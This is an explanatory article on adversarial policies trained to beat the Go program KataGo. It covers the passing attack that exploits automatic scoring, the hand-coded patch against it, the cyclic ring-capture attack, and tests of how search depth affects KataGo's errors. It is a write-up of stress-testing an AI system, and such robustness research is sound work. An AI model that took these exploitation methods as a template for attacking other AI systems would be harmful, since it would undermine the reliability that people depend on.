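# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs and gaps in their board concepts

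## Go, KataGo and what superhuman means

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Programs overtook human players around 2016. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and many professionals study with it.

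In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained programs that beat KataGo in nearly every game but lose to amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes their best attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones (a cyclic group) and then captures the ring, a loss that a beginner could have prevented. This raises the question of what a program learns when it learns to win, and in particular whether its evaluations of the board depend on the same distinctions that human players use.

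### The rules, on a small board

The standard board has 19 by 19 points, but the rules work on any size. In the following position, X marks a Black stone, O a White stone and a dot an empty point.

```
    A B C D E F
6   . . . . . .
5   . . . X . .
4   . . . . . .
3   X X X X X .
2   O O O O X X
1   . O O . O X
```

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole chain comes off the board. White's chain in the lower left has six stones (A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and C1) and two liberties, A1 and D1. The White stone at E1 is a separate chain whose only liberty is D1. Black's long chain has eight stones and six liberties, A4 to E4 and F3. F3 touches two of the chain's stones but counts as one liberty.

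Players mostly think in units larger than chains. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) uses "group" for stones that belong together without necessarily touching. White's seven stones are a group because both chains depend on the empty point at D1 and in practice will live or die together.

Which of the two happens depends on eyes, which are enclosed empty points inside a group. A player may not put a stone where it would have no liberties unless the move captures something, so the opponent can fill an eye only when it is the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is alive because each eye is a liberty that prevents the opponent from filling the other. White seems to have two eyes, at A1 and D1.

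The eye at D1 is false, though. Black can play there because the move captures the stone at E1 by taking its last liberty. White's other six stones then have one liberty left, at A1, and Black captures them by playing there. Filling D1 first doesn't help White, because it joins all the stones into one chain of eight with a single liberty, which Black then captures. If the stone at E2 were White instead of Black, E1 would belong to the main chain, the eye at D1 would be real, and no Black move could kill the group.

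The same corner shows the ko rule. After Black plays D1 and captures the stone at E1, White could play E1 and capture the stone at D1, which would restore the earlier position, and the players could repeat this forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so White has to play somewhere else first, and Black uses the time to capture at A1. Several kos on the board make longer cycles possible, so most rule sets have a superko rule against repeating any earlier position. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes positional superko, which compares only the stones, from situational superko, which also considers whose turn it is.

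Some groups live without two eyes. In a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one loses stones, so neither player plays there.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. In the position above they would agree that White's seven stones are dead, and Black would own all 36 points. Programs need a way to count without negotiation. Wang and colleagues held their matches under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which use area scoring and don't remove stones by agreement. Each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their stones. If both players passed in the position above, White would score 9 points, for seven stones and two enclosed points, and Black would score 27. Black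 would have to capture the stones to get the other nine points.

Before the count, KataGo's slightly milder version of these rules removes enemy stones inside the territory of a pass-alive group, which is a group the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. Black's eight-stone chain is not pass-alive, because six White moves in a row would capture it, so the score stays at 27 to 9. One of the attacks on KataGo relies entirely on this difference between the human count and the automatic one. White also receives a fixed bonus for moving second, called komi, which was 6.5 points in the matches of Wang and colleagues.

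### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Tseng and colleagues describe the network's input as 22 yes-or-no facts about each point of the board (such as whether a stone stands there, its colour, and whether it belonged to a recent move) and 19 numbers about the game as a whole, such as which rules apply. Most of this information could come from watching the game and knowing the rules. Some of it is hand-coded Go knowledge, notably a mask marking stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board. Another input marks the moves that superko forbids.

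The position then passes through many convolutional layers. A convolution combines each point with its near neighbours, so information crosses the board a few points at a time. KataGo also shares information across the whole board through global pooling layers, which reduce the activity at all points to a few summary figures and feed these back to every point. These figures do not record which stones are connected to each other.

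KataGo uses two of its network's outputs to choose moves. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the probability of winning from the position. The network has further outputs, among them forecasts of which player will own each point at the end of the game and of the opponent's next move. Wang and colleagues note that these are used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

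The search looks ahead from the current position by growing a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Visits are the number of positions it examines before each move. Every step starts at the root and walks down the tree until it comes to a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it. At each fork where it is KataGo's turn, the walk goes to the continuation $c$ with the highest value of

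$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $x$ is the position at the fork, and $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value head's estimates over $c$ and all positions examined beneath it. The policy head's probability for the move to $c$ is $\pi(x)[c]$, $S$ counts the positions examined at and below a point of the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average value estimate. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. At the opponent's forks, the search reverses the formula and follows the move that is worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo picks a move at random, favouring moves with more visits.

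In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, a natural-looking move has a policy probability of 0.7 and an average value of 0.6, while an odd-looking one has a policy probability of 0.01 and a provisional value of 0.5 before its first visit. If these are the only two candidates that matter, the search first tries the odd move after about 220 visits to the natural one, so a search of 128 visits would never examine it, however good it is.

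More visits help for this reason, and also because deeper positions are often easier to judge. When the search reaches a finished game, it uses the actual result instead of an estimate. But $\bar V$ is an average of the value head's estimates, so if the value head makes the same misjudgement throughout a branch of the tree, averaging over the branch reproduces it. The search has to get past the affected positions before it can correct the error.

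### What the value head forecasts

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and nobody programmed it with a definition of a living group. Its training procedure follows that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaGo. Training moves the policy head towards the choices that the search made, and the value head towards the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the next round of training. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network at the time of their main experiments had taken 56.6 million games and at least 15,881 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. In the later part of that run, which used volunteers' machines, KataGo used 1,500 visits for its full searches and 250 for the quicker ones.

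The value head thus estimates how often the player to move would win if KataGo played both sides from that position on. This estimate will agree with the outcome under perfect play wherever KataGo plays well enough, but it can differ where both copies make the same mistake. Suppose a group is dead, but neither copy plays the moves that would capture it or save it, and the game ends with the stones still on the board. The automatic count scores them as living. The result then enters the training data as evidence that the group's owner was winning, and the next round of training reinforces the error.

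Predicting the owner of each point does not solve this problem, because the labels come from the final boards of the same games. But it does give the network training signal about life and death at every point on the board, as well as about who won. A shortage of training signal in ordinary positions is therefore unlikely to explain KataGo's mistakes.

Wu had already tried to make self-play less narrow by varying the board size, komi and rules during training. Tseng and colleagues report that 14 percent of KataGo's self-play games also start from chosen positions that would otherwise rarely come up, including a notoriously difficult corner opening, the Flying Dagger. Choosing positions this way addresses only the gaps that someone has already thought of.

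### Superhuman as a rating

Strong programs seldom play rated games against the best humans, so the claim that KataGo is superhuman rests on a series of comparisons. These use Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results; a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91 percent of games. Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and made successive comparisons from there to KataGo's 2022 network.

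| Player | Basis for the rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest human in 2022 | Published ranking | 3845 |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype, 80,000 visits | Assumed to win at least 90% against that player | 4245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | 150 points above the prototype | 4395 |
| KataGo's best 2019 network, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo when both use 1,600 visits | 4395 |
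| The same network, 1,600 visits | Extrapolation from games at other visit counts: 834 lower | 3561 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits: 823 lower | 2738 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, 8 visits | 325 above no search | 3063 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, 512 visits | 1,762 above no search | 4500 |

Without search, the 2022 network is estimated to play at the level of a weak professional. This is consistent with a separate test on KGS, an online Go server, where a slightly older network playing without search ranked alongside Europe's top hundred players. The 2022 network's rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time the visits double, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it passes the best humans at about 128 visits.

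Tseng and colleagues derived their figure of 64 visits from the same ladder, with newer networks at the top. They kept 2738 as the anchor and played KataGo's network of December 2023 against older ones. At 64 visits, its rating was 3951, which is 1,213 points above the anchor. The highest rating any human had reached was 3877, so "superhuman" at this threshold means a modest lead of 74 points, or an expected score of about 60 percent against a player with that record rating.

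Several steps in this estimate are uncertain. Twenty wins out of twenty support a win rate of at least about 83 percent at the usual level of confidence, and Wang and colleagues say that their 90 percent is an assumption. The step between 1,600 and 80,000 visits is an extrapolation. The calculation also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. The attacks violate this assumption, since KataGo loses to a program that loses to amateurs. Still, KataGo's strength in ordinary play is not in serious doubt. KataGo had 4,096 visits in many of the attack games. At that setting, Tseng and colleagues report a rating of about 5,120 for the 2022 network, more than 1,200 points above the human record, so an error of several hundred points would still leave it well ahead.

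### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

A more direct comparison came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18.5 points. He resigned the first game on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July.

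Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to answer within 20 seconds on fairly powerful hardware, a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. If that figure counts visits, it is about 200 times the threshold of 128.

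Shin does not seem to have used a trick. Press accounts describe ordinary strong Go. The second game featured a memorised opening sequence of more than 50 moves and a well-timed attack on a large group in the centre, and the third was a quiet game about territory. Before the match, as quoted in International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said that an even game against AI was currently impossible to win. Afterwards he said he could not promise to beat KataGo consistently even with two stones. At a press conference on 14 July, covered in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, he recalled that until the organisers invited him, he had never lost a practice game with three stones or won one with two. That puts the gap between KataGo and the best human at around two or three stones, which is well below the six that some analysts had suggested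 but still large at this level.

The match also shows that a win probability from a program like KataGo may not hold for a human player. With two extra stones, Black starts at about 99 percent. Shin had lost all of those early practice games from there, and he lost the first match game after his probability had again passed 99 percent. That figure may have been accurate for KataGo playing itself, but it was a poor forecast for Shin, who is a weaker player.

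Ratings and handicaps both measure average results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. A kind of position that came up once in ten thousand such games would hardly affect either measure, even if KataGo lost every time. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard called human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer can, at any point in a game, hand some of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no point at which that human, acting deliberately and without hindsight, would consistently get a substantially better result. A high rating does not by definition guarantee this, so whether a program that plays better than every human is also human-robust is an empirical question.

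## Adversarial policies: opponents trained to beat one fixed player

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim, using only legal moves. It learns to lead the victim into positions that the victim handles worst, which ordinary opponents seldom do. It need not play well against anyone else.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea with simulated robots. In one of their games, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. They trained a new blocker against a fixed runner that had learned through self-play, using less than 3 percent as many training steps as the runner had needed. The new blocker never stood up and lay contorted on the ground, yet the runner failed in 86 percent of its attempts, compared with 47 percent against a normal blocker.

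The runner's input includes the positions of the blocker's joints. When the researchers replaced these with fixed values, the runner beat the fallen blocker 99 percent of the time. The blocker had therefore been winning through its effect on the runner's input rather than by physically obstructing it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time.

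### Changing the position or changing the opponent

Most earlier attacks on neural networks alter the input, for example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to Go by adding one or two meaningless stones to positions from recorded games and looking for cases where the program then made a serious mistake. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the win estimate of KataGo with 800 visits by no more than 10 percentage points. In one example, two such stones led KataGo to rescue four of its own stones when it could have killed a large enemy group.

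When KataGo used no search, the attack found at least one such position in each of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. When KataGo searched with 50 visits, the attack still succeeded on 58 percent of the games if it targeted the win estimate and 68 percent if it targeted the choice of move. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples and quickly agreed in 90 percent of cases that the added stones made no difference.

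These results show that KataGo misjudges some positions that amateurs can judge, but they don't show that an opponent could reach those positions. Players can't add extra stones in a real game, especially not stones of the other player's colour. Wang and colleagues also point out that the network's input includes the recent moves, so the altered position implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. Anyone who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way of steering a game into their positions. An adversarial policy has to reach such positions while KataGo chooses its own moves.

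### Non-transitivity

An opponent that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. A more efficient training method could produce a stronger program, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They look instead for non-transitivity, a cycle like rock-paper-scissors in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Two tests suggest that the adversaries are weak players against humans. One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the strongest versions of both adversaries and won as Black and as White. The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary as a public bot on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

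When the adversaries played the researcher, they chose their moves as if facing KataGo, so an accurate model of the human opponent might have helped them. Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because their adversaries often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let $v_i^*$ be the result that perfect play guarantees from seat $i$, which in Go is Black or White. Finally, let $b(\pi)$ be the best response to a player $\pi$, meaning the opponent that holds $\pi$ to its lowest average result, $v_i(\pi, b(\pi))$. Then

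$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\big[v_i^* - v_i(\pi, b(\pi))\big].$$

The two guaranteed results add up to 1, because one side's win is the other side's loss. If the best response wins a share $w$ of its games, playing each colour in half of them, then $\pi$ averages $1-w$ and the formula reduces to $w - \tfrac{1}{2}$. A perfect player scores 0, and the worst possible score is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

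Nobody can compute the best response in Go, because that would mean searching the whole game tree. The best response does at least as well against the victim as any trained adversary, so an adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. For example, an adversary that wins 99.9 percent of its games shows that the exploitability is at least 0.499. If an adversary wins no games, that is only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit, because a better adversary may exist.

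Timbers and colleagues found that a trained opponent can miss some of a player's weaknesses. They calculated the exact exploitability of a simple poker player that always calls, and their trained opponent found only 69 percent of it. In chess, they could exploit an AlphaZero-style program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not after it had trained for 100,000. They suspect that the adversary lost every game from the start and so had no wins to learn from.

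A strong player can still be highly exploitable. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. KataGo is not perfect, so some sequence of moves must beat it. It is more informative to measure how hard such a sequence is to find, so Wang and colleagues report the compute used to train their adversaries along with the win rates.

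### Why self-play seemed to offer protection

In self-play, a program always faces an opponent as good as itself. An easy exploit should come up early, make the program lose games and disappear with further training. A mathematical result supports this expectation for fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play in which each new version of a player is the best response to the average of all earlier versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average converges to a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit a player at equilibrium.

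Actual self-play only approximates this procedure. A learner that always trains to beat its own latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it would switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that non-transitivity matters less as skill rises. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and the amount of non-transitivity as the width. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat each other in cycles, and narrow at the upper end, where the stronger player wins.

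Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their proof, each strategy encodes its identity in its early stones, and the two players then steer the game to the result the cycle requires. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so these strategies belong in the wide middle. The evidence for the narrow upper end is empirical. They found the expected shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for xiangqi (Chinese chess), where more than 10,000 online games between people showed the strongest non-transitivity at middling ratings.

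If KataGo were near the narrow end, a weak player should not be able to beat it. But human game records contain few players who have prepared only to beat one opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that training against a chosen set of opponents can produce very weak strategies that happen to beat those opponents. They cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

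The conflict is sharper in their mathematical model, which sorts strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all the strategies in a cycle must be in the same layer. The adversary, KataGo, the professionals and the amateurs form a cycle, so the model would have to put all four in one layer, and any narrow upper end would begin somewhere above KataGo.

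### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. This is realistic, and even a little strict, since anyone can download KataGo and read the weights. KataGo stays fixed throughout, so the adversary faces a one-player problem in which KataGo's replies are part of the environment.

The training follows KataGo's own procedure with a few changes. The adversary plays its games against KataGo, a setup called victim-play. The training data includes only positions from the adversary's turns, so that the adversary learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

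The adversary's search also draws each of KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy head, whereas an ordinary search models the opponent as choosing the reply that is worst for the searching player. At the adversary's turns, the search uses the usual formula with the adversary's own network. When averaging values, it leaves out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo answers at one point, and KataGo's policy head gives that point a 5 percent probability. An ordinary search would eventually find the refutation and rate the trap as nearly worthless. The adversary's search would rate it at about 0.95, which is correct against this opponent but far too high against anyone who sees the answer.

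This model of KataGo is nearly exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo searches. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the researchers trained with the less accurate model and gave the adversary 600 visits.

The adversary started from random weights. The study's assumptions ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also makes training more likely to find a weakness than to produce another strong Go player. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's 2022 network, and evaluating a position takes about one forty-eighth as much computation.

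A random player loses every game to KataGo, the situation that Timbers and colleagues suspected in chess. The adversary can still learn from lost games because its network has the same additional outputs as KataGo's, such as the forecast of who will own each point. The researchers also used a curriculum, drawing on the versions of KataGo that its developers saved during training and published. The adversary started against a weaker version and moved on when it won more than half its games. For the passing attack, the curriculum had six versions, all without search. For the cyclic attack, it began with a much weaker network and later raised KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits.

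Timbers and colleagues had also given their adversary the opponent's policy to use in its search. According to Wang and colleagues, they reported in a 2022 version of their work that the adversary won 90 percent of games against an AlphaZero replica without search and 65 percent against the replica with 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain, and Wang and colleagues' estimates for 800 visits range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

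### The passing attack

The first adversary this method produced won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's 2022 network, which played without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 days on one V100 GPU, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, and the game ends. The automatic count leaves the scattered stones on the board, so the empty points around them count for neither player.

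In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent every time, but its actual win rate was 1.2 percent. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although a single pass by the adversary would make it lose by 86.

A made-up final board shows how both numbers can fit the same position. In this example, which ignores komi, the adversary owns a corner of 113 points. On the rest of the board, the adversary has 40 scattered stones and KataGo has 67 stones.

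| | KataGo | Adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human count, after removing the 40 stones | 248 | 113 | KataGo wins by 135 |
| Automatic count, with the 40 stones in place | 67 | 153 | Adversary wins by 86 |

The difference comes from the 40 stones and the 141 empty points around them. KataGo's forecast is close to what a human player would expect from such a board.

A neural network can learn to forecast these games correctly. On the adversary's second-to-last move, its value head predicted a 98.6 percent win rate, and the adversary won 98.8 percent of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's forecast fails because the games look very different from those it had played against itself. But as with the robots, unfamiliar play alone is not enough. A simple program that plays random moves along the outermost free points of the board won 45 percent of its games as White, mostly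 because of komi, and almost none as Black.

The passing attack also depends on the specific network and on KataGo searching very little. As the adversary specialised in the 2022 network, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22 percent. Giving KataGo 8 visits reduced the adversary's win rate to 15 percent. An adversary using the more accurate model of KataGo's search won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but 8 percent at 16, and neither form of the attack worked at 32. This is probably because even a small search reaches the second pass and can use the actual result. KataGo becomes superhuman at around 64 to 128 visits, so the passing attack never beat a superhuman player.

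Timbers and colleagues had found the same kind of exploit in their AlphaZero-style Go program, and they describe how search can fail to prevent it. The policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly explored it until the end. The value head then rated the position after a pass as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered this estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

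### The hard-coded defence

Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hand-coded rule. KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, which is roughly the area enclosed by its pass-alive groups. It also may not play inside that territory, where it might fill in its own liberties. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the passing adversary. The rule had little effect on KataGo's strength. The patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

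The patch created a new weakness in seki, where the right move is to pass. In one position the researchers describe, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play, loses its stones and then the game by 25.5 points. An adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions consistently and beat the patched KataGo but not the original.

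### Board judgement or scoring convention

Lan and colleagues objected that the passing adversary still loses to KataGo "based on realistic judgments". Players normally apply the automatic count only after capturing all the dead stones, and by that standard KataGo had won. Timbers and colleagues acknowledged the same problem with their own result, since human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero.

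Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. Its training varied the rules and gave them to the network as input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common as any others. Wu estimated that they made up a few percent of the training data, or 10 to 20 percent counting variants that differ only in ways that don't matter here, such as the ko rule. KataGo has optional settings that encourage it to pass as a human would, but the researchers had switched them off. Every set of rules that KataGo supports scores the final board automatically, without relying on the players to agree which stones are dead.

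The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake. The network had the information it needed to predict the result, and its prediction was almost always wrong. But the mistake was about what happens after a pass, and it doesn't show that KataGo misjudged which stones were alive. KataGo won every game when the patch made it play on. The adversary is too weak a player for these wins to prove that its scattered stones were dead against perfect play, but Wang and colleagues themselves say that a human might well have passed in the same position, regarding the game as won. The passing attack is therefore weak evidence about how KataGo divides up the board, and if anything it suggests that KataGo and human players judged these groups the same way.

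It would be more telling if KataGo also lost under human scoring. For the next round of training, the researchers kept the patch in place to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack", according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

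## The cyclic attack: how a weak player beats KataGo

With the patch in place, training produced an adversary that wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, surrounds that ring with a looser one, and captures KataGo's ring. The scoring rules don't explain these losses, because KataGo's stones are captured before scoring begins.

For a while the researchers doubted that their method would work against the patched KataGo. In the discussion under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, their summary of the project for general readers, one of them recalls that they considered cancelling the training run but let it continue because some processors were idle. The adversary's win rate jumped a few days later.

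### The trap in a small diagram

The following invented position shows the idea on part of a larger board. KataGo plays Black (X) and the adversary plays White (O). The dots are White's eyes, and the letters mark other empty points. The top row belongs to a Black group that is alive, and White's outer stones are safe.

```
X X X X X X X X X
O O O O a O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X b O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
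O X O O O O c X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O O O O O O
```

Black's ring has 20 stones and three liberties, at a, b and c. The White group inside has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. The ring has no eyes, because White can play at b and c from the inside. If Black plays at a, the ring connects to the living group at the top and is safe. If White plays there first, the ring has two liberties left and can't escape. White then plays at b and c and captures all 20 stones. Black gets two moves in the meantime, but no move can save the ring.

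A human player would count the liberties and play at a. If the ring were already safe, that move would gain almost nothing, and Black would do better to take territory elsewhere. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe, possibly because its network counts the same liberties several times around the ring.

The rings in real games are larger and less regular, and they need space. When KataGo played with 8,192 visits on boards of different sizes, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, which are also the sizes on which it sets up a ring.

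### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the research team, analysed a typical game, which *Adversarial policies in Go* reproduces in full. KataGo played Black with the passing patch and 1,600 visits. A slightly earlier version of the final adversary played White with 600 visits.

White's first moves were so poor that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 percent. According to Pelrine, a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage in that position.

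At move 20, White began to build a small, compact group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere, White played low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped White later. KataGo tends to ignore enemy moves in areas where it is already strong, so White could add stones there unanswered.

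At move 74, White started using the apparently dead stones to encircle KataGo's stones in the upper left, which formed a closed loop. The encirclement took more than a hundred moves, and KataGo was still far ahead on points.

At move 189, KataGo had its last chance to save the ring with a single stone and go on to win by a huge margin. Pelrine considers the saving moves trivial for any human who plays at KataGo's normal level, and he thinks someone with a few months' experience might find them. KataGo played a different move, which left the ring with no escape, and White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

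In most of these games, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99 percent for a long time and then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. A second published game, in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and without the patch, follows this pattern less neatly.

| Move | KataGo's forecast that it will win |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
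| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | The adversary captures the ring |

The swings came during a ko fight, which can change who is ahead from one move to the next. But the adversary's forecasts changed much more slowly and were less confident, which suggests that much of the swinging came from how KataGo evaluated the position.

### Win rates against the 2022 network

Wang and colleagues tested the final adversary, always with 600 visits, against KataGo's 2022 network at several levels of search.

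| KataGo's visits | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The adversary does about equally well with and without the patch, so it isn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between 82 and 72 percent could be chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games, but the drop from 97 percent is too large to be chance.

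The games are seldom close. At ten million visits, the adversary's published wins range from 89.5 to 167.5 points, and one of its losses was by 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so the result depends on whether the capture succeeds.

The final adversary was trained for about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, using 14 percent as much computing as KataGo. It played only about a million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's total, but many of them took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. These figures are all for a network from before KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an adapted adversary won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at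 4,096 visits.

KataGo's wins against the adversary do not necessarily show that it saw the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that an earlier version of the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary got KataGo to build a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected to another group. Those moves might mean that KataGo recognised the threat, but they also look like routine moves for finishing off a won game.

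The same thing happened at one million visits. The adversary lost nine of those 50 games, but Pelrine found that it had reached a winning position in five of the nine, so KataGo had been in a lost position in at least 46 games. The adversary went wrong in those five because its search modelled KataGo as playing without look-ahead. The search therefore didn't predict that KataGo would defend, and the adversary delayed the capture. When the researchers used a model of KataGo that also searched, the adversary found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in some of them, but one required 100,000. KataGo's better results at high visit counts are therefore partly due to the adversary's poor model of its opponent.

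### A wrong evaluation or too little look-ahead

A program that searches can lose because its value function misjudges the positions it looks at, or because it never looks at the positions that matter. We can't tell from the win rates which of these is the cause. Apart from the problem with the adversary's model, KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one.

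To get around this, the researchers tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. He took the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. They did the same with six other positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

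| KataGo's visits | Right move in the ten positions | Right move in the six positions close to capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo had not solved two positions in the first set. It chose a losing move in one and a move that only postponed the decision in the other. The last of the six positions close to capture took between 1 and 2.5 million visits to solve.

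The results for the six positions are especially hard to explain by a lack of look-ahead. KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits, and three moves is a short sequence to read. Yet with 5,000 visits it failed to prevent the capture in any of the six. It had enough visits to find the danger but used them to search other moves.

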